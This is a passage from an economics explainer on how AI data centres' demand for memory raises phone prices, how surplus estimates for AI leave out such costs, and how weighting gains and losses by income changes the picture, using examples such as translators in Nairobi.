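Phone buyers lose $3,500, but the real resource cost is $1,000, the value of the 25 phones that don't get made (25 × $40). Total surplus rises if the data centre's memory produces more than $1,000 of benefit. The owners paid $1,500 for the memory, so they at least expect it to. Higher phone prices can therefore be defended on the grounds that the memory is going where it is worth more, but this defence depends on the owners' expectations being right. If they are building too much because they fear falling behind their rivals, the memory could sit in half-empty data centres while people go without phones.

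The surplus estimates for AI include none of the $3,500. A survey respondent who wants $50 a month to give up chatbots isn't thinking about AI's effect on phone prices, and one person quitting wouldn't bring the old price back. People who never use AI pay the higher price too. A full account for consumers would subtract the whole $3,500 from AI users' gains, while one for society would subtract only $1,000. Subtracting the whole $3,500 from society's gain without counting the memory makers' gains would make AI look much worse than it is.

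Electricity and engineers' time are real resource costs too, but AI companies pay for them, so profit figures already subtract them. Those figures leave out the harm from power station pollution, because AI companies don't pay the people who breathe it.

### Who gains and who loses?

IDC forecasts that sales of phones under $200 will fall by 353 million, more than the fall of about 314 million in all phone sales. Sales of phones at $200 or more would rise from roughly 734 million to 773 million, including some formerly cheap phones that now cost more than $200. The people who lose most are those who could only just afford a phone before.

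Adding up gains and losses in dollars ignores differences in income. Suppose AI is worth $60 a year to someone who lives on $60,000 a year, and raises the price of a phone by $40 for someone who lives on $3,000. The net gain is $20. But the $60 is 0.1 percent of the richer person's income, while the $40 is 1.3 percent of the poorer person's. If equal percentages count equally, as in the index that Reinsdorf describes, the $40 loss is as bad as an $800 loss would be for the richer person.

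Weighting by income can also make AI look better, because some of the largest benefits of free translation may go to recent immigrants with low incomes. Frey expects machine translation to help small businesses in cities such as Nairobi and Dhaka bid for foreign projects. But the Financial Times points out that workers in poorer countries benefited from the boom in online freelance work and could now lose much of that work to AI. If a German company saves $500 by using software instead of a translator in Nairobi, and the translator finds no other work, the dollar total barely changes, but the switch counts as a loss under almost any weighting by income.

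Leaving the weights out counts every dollar equally, which is also a choice of weights. Some economists prefer to do this because choosing weights is a moral judgment on which people disagree. Studies could instead publish gains and losses separately for each income group, so that readers can apply their own weights. The Stanford survey could do this for American users, but it would still leave out the translator in Nairobi and anyone who doesn't use AI, including people who want free translation but can't afford to replace a broken phone.
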